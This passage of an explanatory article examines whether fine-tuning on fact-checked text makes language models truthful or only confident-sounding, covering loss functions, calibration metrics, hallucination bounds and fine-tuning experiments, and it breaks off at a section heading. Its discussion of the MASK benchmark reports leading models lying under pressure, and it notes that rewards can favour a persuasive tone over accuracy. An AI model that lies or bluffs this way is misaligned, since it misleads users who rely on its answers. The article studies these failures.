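# Whether training on expert-verified text makes language models truthful or only makes them sound authoritative

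## What verified text is and how its effect can be measured

Verified text is writing whose factual statements a qualified person has checked against sources before a developer uses it to train a language model. AI companies pay journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals to produce it. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits the text in its training data. People disagree about what the checking adds to this process. The model might learn the facts in the text, a wider tendency to state true things, or only the manner of a careful writer.

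Suppose a draft biography of a hydrologist, Karin Lindqvist, says she was born in Stockholm in 1951 and won a national science prize. A fact-checker consults the parish register and changes Stockholm to Uppsala, then cuts the prize after finding no record of it. The corrected biography becomes a training example, as the ideal answer to "Tell me about Karin Lindqvist." Later, a user asks the trained model about a Portuguese bridge engineer whom nobody on the project looked up.

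Knowing Lindqvist's birthplace doesn't help the model write about the engineer. If the checker's work helps there at all, the model must have learned something more general than the correction. But it may have learned only how a sober, well-ordered biography sounds, and a user who reads its paragraph about the engineer can't easily tell which.

### How the text gets into the model

Developers train models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not yet answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about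 executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model learns to reproduce example answers word by word, and this is where the Lindqvist biography enters. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer and leave out those of the question:

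$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that token. The loss is large when the model assigns the example answer a low probability.

The formula has no term for truth, so a checker affects the model only by choosing which tokens are the targets. Suppose that after the words "born in" the base model gives Stockholm a probability of 30% and Uppsala 2%, and treat each name as one token. If the checker has corrected the biography from Stockholm to Uppsala, Uppsala contributes −ln 0.02, or 3.91, to the loss, and training raises its probability. At 90%, the contribution has fallen to 0.11. If the checker had missed the error, Stockholm would have contributed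 1.20, and training would have raised its probability by the same procedure.

Standard SFT treats every token in the example as the one correct continuation, an assumption that Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) spell out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. A low probability on a target token can mean that the target is doubtful, or that the model lacks knowledge the example should teach. Standard SFT trains the model toward the token equally strongly in either case. It also gives "Uppsala" no more weight in the sum than "the" or a comma, although only a few tokens in the biography carry what the fact-checker established and the rest carry grammar, order and tone.

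Preference training raises the probability of whole answers that a judge prefers and lowers that of answers the judge likes less. In the classic version, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers. For a preferred answer with score $r_c$ and a rejected one with score $r_r$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. These objectives have no term for truth either, so truth affects training only as far as the judge recognises and rewards it. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker, such as one for mathematics, tests whether the answer is right. There is no such check for a biography unless somebody builds one.

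### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A good answer about the engineer could owe its quality to any of several things. Truthfulness is the degree to which what a model asserts is true. Honesty is agreement between what it asserts and what it internally treats as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the distinction into logic, with a third property, being undeluded, for a system whose beliefs are all true:

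- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs will be truthful, but an honest system can still sincerely repeat a mistake. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because it can be tested by comparing statements with the world. Testing honesty requires finding out what a machine believes, and a machine may not have beliefs. They also saw a loophole in an honesty standard, because a developer who rewards both honesty and convenient falsehoods gives the system an incentive to believe the falsehoods.

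Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In fine-tuning, knowledge means the facts the base model can produce when questioned. Style covers tone, structure, fluency, hedging and citation format, regardless of whether the content is true.

Lindqvist's birthplace illustrates how these properties differ. If a model has wrongly stored Stockholm as her birthplace and answers "Stockholm", it is honest but untruthful. If it instead answers "Uppsala" because fine-tuning trained it to repeat that phrase, it is truthful but, by the definition above, dishonest. When only one of these two properties fails, the stored fact is wrong or missing. A model with no record of her that replies "I don't know" lacks only knowledge. A model that names ten birthplaces correctly but says it is "about 50% sure" of each is only poorly calibrated. The Llama base model's answer about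 the president, which starts correctly but then gets lost in scraps of web text, is mainly a failure of style.

Verified text can produce the second of those cases, because fact-checkers compare a sentence with sources, not with what the model has stored. If a true sentence contradicts the stored information, SFT trains the model to assert it anyway, and experiments are needed to find out whether the stored information then changes.

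Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *The MASK Benchmark* that a model can be knowledgeable without being honest. They established what a model treats as true by repeatedly asking it neutral questions, then gave it prompts with a reason to state the opposite and compared the answers. Ten leading models of the time lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

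A model can score as truthful without giving any information. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score perfectly. *TruthfulQA* therefore scores informativeness as well. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%.

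Researchers have to test whether a model knows a fact by questioning it, because nobody can read facts directly from its parameters. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked the base model each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct. "Hallucinations" in the title means fluent, plausible but false statements by a model.

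*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence supports a claim from whether the base model knows it. The model may not know a claim that evidence supports, and may reliably produce one that evidence contradicts. The fact-checker establishes for Lindqvist whether evidence supports a claim, but has no information about whether the base model knows it.

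### Putting a number on confidence

Two measures of calibration are in common use. For expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives the usual form:

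$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$. The Brier score, which *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) defines as the mean squared error between confidence and correctness, needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

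Suppose a model names ten birthplaces. It is 90% confident in five and gets three of them right, and it is 50% confident in the other five and gets four right. Its confidence is 0.3 too high in the first group and 0.3 too low in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. For the Brier score, each of the three right answers at 90% adds 0.01, each of the two wrong ones adds 0.81, and each of the five answers at 50% adds 0.25. The total is 2.90, which divided by ten answers gives a score of 0.29.

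ECE depends on how the answers are divided into bins. If all ten answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 70% and seven of the ten are right, so the ECE drops to zero even though the model has not changed.

The Brier score avoids that problem but mixes calibration with accuracy, as *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) notes. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets seven out of ten right scores 0.21, while one that is 90% confident and gets nine out of ten right scores a better 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. So if a model's Brier score improves after training on verified text, the model may only be getting more answers right, and one also has to check its accuracy and ECE.

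### Counting supported claims

Long answers often mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in biographies contained both supported and unsupported information, so a verdict on a whole sentence is too coarse. They split each answer into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked separately, and computed the share that a chosen source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of these shares over all the answers it gives. They tested models only on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

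For example, a model asked about a Portuguese engineer might reply that he was an engineer, was born in Porto, was born in 1928, studied in Lisbon and built two bridges over the Douro. The reference source supports three of these five claims, so the answer scores 0.6. The model's answer about a better-known person contains ten claims, nine of them supported, and scores 0.9. When asked about a third person, the model declines to answer, which researchers call abstention.

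Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of the average, so the FActScore is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Becker and colleagues count an abstention as a fully supported answer, so the same three responses score (0.6 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. If the model had also declined to answer about the engineer, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.97. A model can raise its score under either rule by saying less, and any comparison of training methods has to account for this weakness.

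The choice of scoring rule can determine how impressive a result looks. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen 3 4B, on ordinary answers by crowd workers, and then on versions of those answers without the claims that the base model could not consistently recall. On 500 biographies, the FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but refusals also rose from 4 to 252. Without the refusals, the averages are roughly 34 for the ordinary training and 52 for the stripped version. That is still a real gain, but less than half the size, and the people the second model still described were probably the easier ones. The number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Whether the second model is better depends on how much a false sentence harms the reader compared with a missing one.

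### What the model might have learned

With these measures in hand, the question about the engineer turns into four hypotheses that one can test.

The most literal explanation is that the model learns new facts, such as Lindqvist's connection to Uppsala. If so, the value of verified text depends on how many subjects it covers, and answers about the engineer, whom it doesn't cover, should not improve.

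A more hopeful idea is that the model learns to be truthful in general. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is possible because reliable sources of web text resemble each other, for instance in their formality or the facts they agree on. A model can therefore form an internal representation of a truthful kind of writer, called a persona, and fine-tuning on true answers shifts its output towards that persona. If so, fine-tuning on a modest number of verified biographies should reduce false statements about the engineer, and also about medicine and law, while fine-tuning on false answers should increase them just as widely. The paper leaves open whether the persona tracks truth or only surface features that tend to accompany it. This matters because a persona based only on surface features would be hard to distinguish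 from a tone.

It is also possible that the model makes better use of knowledge it already has. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the passage that originally led up to them. But when asked about the same facts in differently worded questions, without step-by-step reasoning, these models failed to recall 25–33%. Fine-tuning might close some of that gap, in which case it would help with the engineer only if pretraining had covered him.

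Training may instead change only the model's tone. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the output as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but accuracy on a standard set of factual questions did not improve. One answer about machine-learning algorithms followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was wrong throughout. The training text came from a model, not a fact-checker, so the result applies to verified text only by analogy. Lambert disputes the broader claim that post-training is superficial, pointing out that heavy reinforcement learning changes how models reason and which problems they can solve. That objection applies less to supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand biographies.

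The most useful ways to distinguish the hypotheses are to test the model on questions unlike its training examples and to train it on text that keeps the same style but is less accurate.

| If the model learns | Answers about Lindqvist | Answers about the engineer | Same style, false facts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Improve | Do not change | It learns the false facts |
| A habit of truthfulness | Improve | Improve, as do answers on unrelated topics | Answers get worse across topics |
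| Better use of its knowledge | Improve if the base model had the facts | Improve if the base model had the facts | Most of the gain disappears |
| Tone alone | Sound better, no more accurate | Sound better, no more accurate | They sound just as good |

The cleanest experiment, suggested by the last column, is to fine-tune one copy of a base model on the uncorrected drafts and another on the corrected versions, with the same requests, lengths and style. Any systematic difference between the two models must then come from the checking. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning cannot isolate the effect of checking, because supervised fine-tuning on almost any decent answers changes tone and format.

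More than one of the hypotheses can be right. Gudibande and colleagues found two effects in a single study. Training on broad conversational data changed the models' style but not their factual accuracy, while training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs modelled on one factual benchmark raised accuracy on that benchmark considerably. The training loss also gives no reason to expect only one effect. A single update on the Lindqvist biography raises the probability of "Uppsala", of the cautious phrase "according to parish records" and of a short final sentence.

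## Why a model can learn from true statements and still make false ones

The fact-checker who changed Stockholm to Uppsala could consult a parish register, but the model that trains on the corrected biography gets only the request and the finished text. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that this difference is enough to make a model assert falsehoods even after training on error-free expert writing.

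### Copying a writer who knows more

Gao's argument concerns behavior cloning, which means training a model to assign high probability to what human experts did. Supervised fine-tuning on verified biographies is an instance. Let $x$ be the text, and let $h$ be the information that the writer has and the model lacks, such as the entry in the register. The writer reads $h$ and then writes, so the text follows the distribution $P(x \mid h)$. The model has no access to $h$. To predict the text as well as possible, it has to average over everything the register might contain, weighting each possibility by its plausibility:

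$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This average predicts text well, but generating text from it can produce false statements. Drawing a text from $P(x)$ is mathematically the same as drawing one $h$ at random from $P(h)$ and then writing what a person who had read that $h$ would write. The output is therefore a guess about the register's contents, worded as firmly as if it came from someone who had read the register.

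Suppose the checked biographies all state birthplaces without hedging, as in "She was born in Uppsala." For the Portuguese engineer, the model gives Porto a probability of 40%, Braga 35% and Coimbra 25%. The biographies haven't taught it to put "perhaps" in a birthplace sentence, so over 100 samples it will write "He was born in Porto" about 40 times and name Braga or Coimbra in the rest, also without hedging.

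If those probabilities are calibrated, a model that always names its top choice is right 40% of the time. A model that samples is right 34.5% of the time, because it names Porto 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases, and so on for the other towns (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345). In a biography with five independent details of this kind, sampling gets all five right about once in 200 attempts, but it states them in the same plain form as the sentences that a checker verified for Lindqvist.

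Flat wording worsens the model's Brier score, on which lower is better. If a plain assertion counts as 100% confidence, always naming Porto scores 0.60. Always naming Porto with the model's own figure of 40% scores 0.24, though the model's information is the same in both cases.

Expressions of doubt have the same problem. Say the checker finds no birthplace for one person in ten and writes that it is not recorded. The model learns to write this for about one person in ten, although it may lack the birthplace of six in ten. It can do somewhat better if it learns that records tend to be missing for obscure people, because it will usually have retained less about them too. But that overlap is luck, since the model is still learning to express doubt from gaps in the archive, when its doubt should depend on what it retained from pretraining.

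Gao also described the reverse case, in which the model has information the writer lacks. If the checker can't trace a Finnish composer's birthplace but the model learned it in pretraining, the biography trains the model to leave it out. Gao thought this less dangerous, though it hides what a model can do and can make it ask questions or run searches it doesn't need. One model can show both faults, overconfident on subjects where the writers were better informed and too cautious where they were worse informed. The gap can also be in skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will copy how rarely they use a calculator.

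*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the averaging step for student agents that learn by copying a teacher. The proof assumes that training finds the best imitation available and that the student can represent any behaviour that depends only on what it observes. Under these assumptions, the student's behaviour in a given situation equals the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the student.

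They illustrated how badly this can go with a game, one version of which has four doors. One door has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide a penalty of 2, and their positions change every round. A teacher who knows the positions always opens the door with the reward of 2. A student who copies the teacher without knowing the positions picks an unlocked door at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The student could have earned 1 every round by learning the combination, but the teacher never uses the lock, so the student has no example to copy. Similarly, a checker with a good archive rarely needs to write "I don't know," so a model trained on the checker's text has few examples of admitting ignorance.

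A wrong guess can also lead to more errors in the text that follows. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) considered two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and a model trained on the choices of an expert who always knew which was which. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability one half. In its training data, however, the chosen box always contained the prize. Once the model has picked box 1, it therefore treats its own guess as evidence and predicts a prize there with certainty, although the correct probability is still 50%. Similarly, a model that has just written "born in Porto" may go on to give the engineer a Porto parish and a Porto school. Ortega and colleagues showed that the error disappears if the model treats its own outputs as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden fact,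 but ordinary text generation does not do this.

### Schulman's version

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning as learning a function that produces answers from that graph. If a training example gives the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output facts from the graph. If another example gives the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph has no entry for *Solo*, the model learns to make up answers, even though the answer in the training data is correct.

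Yoav Goldberg expands on the second case in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). The model may memorise that the film is called *Solo*, which is harmless but doesn't help it answer other questions. Or it may generalise, as developers hope it will from every other example, and learn to answer confidently when it lacks the fact. The person writing the examples can't tell which ones will have this effect, because they don't know which facts the model has already learned. Goldberg saw the same risk in training one model on another's answers, since the two will have learned different facts.

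Gao's argument doesn't require the model to generalise in this way, only to fit the writers' behaviour accurately. Schulman's argument leads to a more specific prediction, that training on correct answers to questions the base model cannot answer will increase false statements elsewhere. Experimenters have since tested this directly by varying the share of unknown facts in the training data.

Schulman's remedy had two stages. Developers would first train the model on examples in which the answer expresses uncertainty, disputes a premise or admits an error, so that it learns to give such responses. Imitation alone would not teach the model when to use them, so reinforcement learning would then do this by scoring the model's own answers. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a lowish one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. With 1 point for a right answer,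 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong one, naming Porto at 40% confidence earns an average of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, which is worse than abstaining. Answering scores better than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds 75%.

Scoring answers is the hard part. According to The Decoder, Schulman acknowledged several difficulties, including that long answers mix true and false claims. The reward models OpenAI then used did not measure how much more correct the preferred answer was. People also approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right", in Schulman's words, so a reward based on their approval can favour an authoritative tone over accuracy. Goldberg added that a model may never produce "I don't know", which leaves nothing to reward, or may learn to say it far too often.

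### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Gao and Schulman wrote about fine-tuning. Two theoretical papers show that pretraining has a similar problem and quantify it.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) looked at "factoids", plausible statements whose truth nobody can work out from other statements. Their example is who ate what for lunch, when, where and why. Arithmetic does not count, because a model can learn the rules. Their simplest bound rests on these assumptions:

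- Each of $n$ training documents is an independent draw from a fixed distribution and contains at most one factoid.
- Every factoid in the training data is true.
- False factoids greatly outnumber true ones: $|F| \le e^{-s}|H|$, where $F$ is the set of facts, $H$ the set of falsehoods, and $s$ measures how rare facts are.
- Given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the world's text.

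Under these assumptions, for any training method, the following holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}_b(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\epsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\epsilon)}{n}}$$

The left side is the share of the model's generated factoids that are false. $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. $\text{Mis}_b(g,p)$ is miscalibration, computed by sorting factoids into $b$ bins by the probability $g$ the model gives them, then comparing those probabilities with the average frequency of the factoids in each bin under $p$, the distribution the training text came from.

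Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, 200,000 of which contain a fact that appears in no other document, and there are 100,000 falsehoods for every fact. With $\epsilon$ set at 0.01, the bound is 0.200 − 0.003 − 0.006, or about 0.19. With 99% probability, at least 19% of the factoids the model generates will be false.

The reasoning starts with Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the facts in a sample appeared only once, about a fifth of the facts in the next batch of text will be new. A model whose probabilities match the world's text must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to factoids absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are 100,000 times as many false ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

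The bound depends heavily on the assumption about rarity. Each birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term is about 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative. Dropping the assumption that unseen facts are equally frequent multiplies that term by $n$, so in the example 0.003 becomes 3,000. *Innovation* (2026), which restates these results and derives complementary bounds, likewise finds that the weaker version becomes uninformative once the corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements.

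Kalai and three co-authors later found a more general route, through classification. Suppose somebody shows you statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and you have to sort them. Any language model can do this job: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and reject it otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

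$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate at sorting ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and the threshold is $1/|E|$. $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible statements and training text without errors. It does not depend on how the model works internally.

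A small example shows how close the bound can come to a model's actual error rate. There are 1,000 people, all equally common in the text, each with one true birthday statement and 364 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It puts 80% of its probability on those true statements and spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people. Each of these guesses has probability 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. It missorts a fifth of the true statements and none of the false ones, an overall sorting error of 10%. Since $\delta$ is zero, the bound is 0.20 − 1/364 = 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365 = 0.199.

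Now suppose the model puts all its probability on the 800 birthdays it has learned. It makes no errors, but $\delta$ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. The same happens if it moves the spare 20% to "I don't know", assuming the training text does not contain that sentence. In both cases, the model avoids errors only by departing from the distribution of its training text. Pretraining discourages this because, whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would lower the training loss.

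Kalai and colleagues also revised the result about facts seen once, so that it covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid reply. In this version each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and the training data gives either that answer or "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

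where $N$ is the number of training examples, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by $N$. This version does work for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model errs at least 18.0% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model errs no more than about 20.1% of the time, so the singleton rate is close to the best that calibration allows.

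All these bounds assume that the training text is true, so flawless fact-checking would only make a corpus meet that assumption. Checking should still prevent some false statements, because models repeat errors in real corpora, but it would not prevent those that come from rare facts. Details from parish registers and local obituaries tend to appear only once. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear many times, and they inferred that invented references to well-known publications have some other cause, such as limited capacity.

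### How the arguments hold up

Gao called imitation miscalibrated, while the theorems are about errors made by calibrated models. These claims are compatible because the theorems concern the probabilities inside the model, and Gao was concerned with the confidence a reader takes from the text. Schulman made this distinction in an earlier interview on the podcast Talk RL. He said the training objective strongly favours calibrated probabilities for the next token, but whether calibration extends to statements of many tokens is a separate question. In the Porto example, the model's 40% probability reflects the right degree of doubt, but the sentence it writes doesn't express that doubt.

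Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of that doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Any one of these replies could pass for a known fact, and only the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. Schulman inferred from the calibration of single tokens that getting a model to express its uncertainty about as well as a person does is not an insurmountable problem. That seems right to me, at least in that the model already contains information about its uncertainty and training has to connect that information to the words it produces.

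Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their bounds apply to models that stay close to the distribution of their training text, and later training can move a model away from it. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made a model less calibrated by shifting its probability towards facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less.

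Commenters objected to Schulman's argument as soon as Goldberg published the write-up. One noted that fine-tuning usually updates the whole network, so it can teach the model about *Solo* instead of teaching it to bluff. That is possible, but it doesn't settle what the model learns about films that are not in the training set. Another commenter cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in which the version trained with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base model and the version with added reinforcement learning. This is evidence against a simple rule that imitation causes hallucination and reinforcement learning fixes it. It is weaker evidence about biographies, because the InstructGPT measure covered tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the writer and the model have the same information.

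Goldberg's conclusion that truthful answers require reinforcement learning is also too strong. Gao's formula depends on a mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's, and developers can reduce that mismatch with supervised fine-tuning alone. They can question the base model first, then write unhedged statements for facts it can produce and "I don't know" where it fails. This gives the model a pattern worth imitating, because the wording of each example depends on what the model can produce. Experiments would have to show whether it applies the pattern correctly to the engineer.

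Retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and placing them in the model's input, reduces the mismatch by giving the model information the writer had. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, states the condition for exact copying: given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. If the register entry is in the prompt, the sentence "She was born in Uppsala" meets this condition. The model no longer has to average over possible entries, and the training example rewards it for reading the one in its prompt.

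Search can still find nothing, and then the model must again guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues add that the usual ways of grading models favour guessing. Even with a document, the model can make mistakes in reasoning or calculation. Retrieval also has to cover everything the writer used. If the biography includes a detail that the checker confirmed in a phone call to Lindqvist's daughter, and no document in the prompt contains it, that sentence again trains the model to make claims that its documents don't support. Gao warned that such a sentence looks the same as the ones that have a source.

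## What happens when checked text contains facts the model does not know

If Schulman's argument is right, a model trained on correct answers it could not have given itself will make more false statements elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a base version of Google's PaLM 2 on short questions and answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The answers were as reliable as Wikidata, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct. The researchers varied how many of the answers the base model already knew.

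### Four grades of knowledge

Their ten prompts per question gave ten most probable answers and 160 random samples. These 170 answers sort each fact into one of four categories:

- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer is correct under all ten prompts.
- MaybeKnown: it is correct under some prompts but not all.
- WeaklyKnown: it is never correct, but at least one of the 160 random samples is.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

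In the full set of questions, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The fact that Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown, because the model's top answer under some prompts was Belmopan.

The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown depends partly on luck. In the Lindqvist example, the model gives Stockholm a 30% probability as the birthplace and Uppsala 2%. Gekhman and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so Uppsala's chance in any one sample drops to at most 0.44%. Even at 0.44%, 160 samples would miss Uppsala about half the time. Still, the Unknown label held up well overall. Whichever category they were trained on, the fine-tuned models answered no more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

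### Slow to learn, and costly once learned

The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed, varied the share of Unknown facts, and tested each model on questions about other facts. A higher share meant lower accuracy however long they trained, but the size of the drop depended heavily on when they stopped training.

Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). By then the model could reproduce most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. When training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs the model could reproduce every example, and including the Unknown ones lowered accuracy considerably. Models trained without them lost very little accuracy from the extra epochs.

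A regression over all the runs, with one data point per epoch, puts numbers on this:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned to reproduce. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86). If half the examples are Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

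Learning unknown facts also made the model worse at other kinds of questions. For example, learning where obscure places are located made it worse at naming who founded a company. On seven relations that never appeared in training, the regression coefficients were +3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95.

Training on one category at a time shows which facts the model loses:

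| Training facts | Accuracy, early stop (%) | Accuracy, 50 epochs (%) | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

The model trained only on Unknown facts got 44% of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong by the end of training, although the base model had answered them correctly under every prompt. When training was stopped early, the model still got 95.6% of them right.

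The most useful training facts were the MaybeKnown ones, which the model already answered correctly some of the time. Compared with training on HighlyKnown facts, which it always answered correctly, training on these raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9% with early stopping, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning helps a model use knowledge it already has. A verified biography of someone the model sometimes answers questions about correctly may therefore be more useful for training than one of a head of state.

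Gekhman and colleagues warn that stopping training early, which looks like an easy fix, may work less well when a developer trains on many tasks at once, each with its own best stopping point. They also tested a single model on answers of a few words, where each example is either known or not. Longer text, such as a biography, mixes known and unknown claims in the same paragraph.

A follow-up experiment replaced every Unknown answer in the half-Unknown training set with "I don't know". At the early stop, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong without the replacement. Training past that point no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. For most uses of a biography, avoiding 35 wrong answers is worth losing 7 right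 ones.

### Overwritten facts or a habit of guessing

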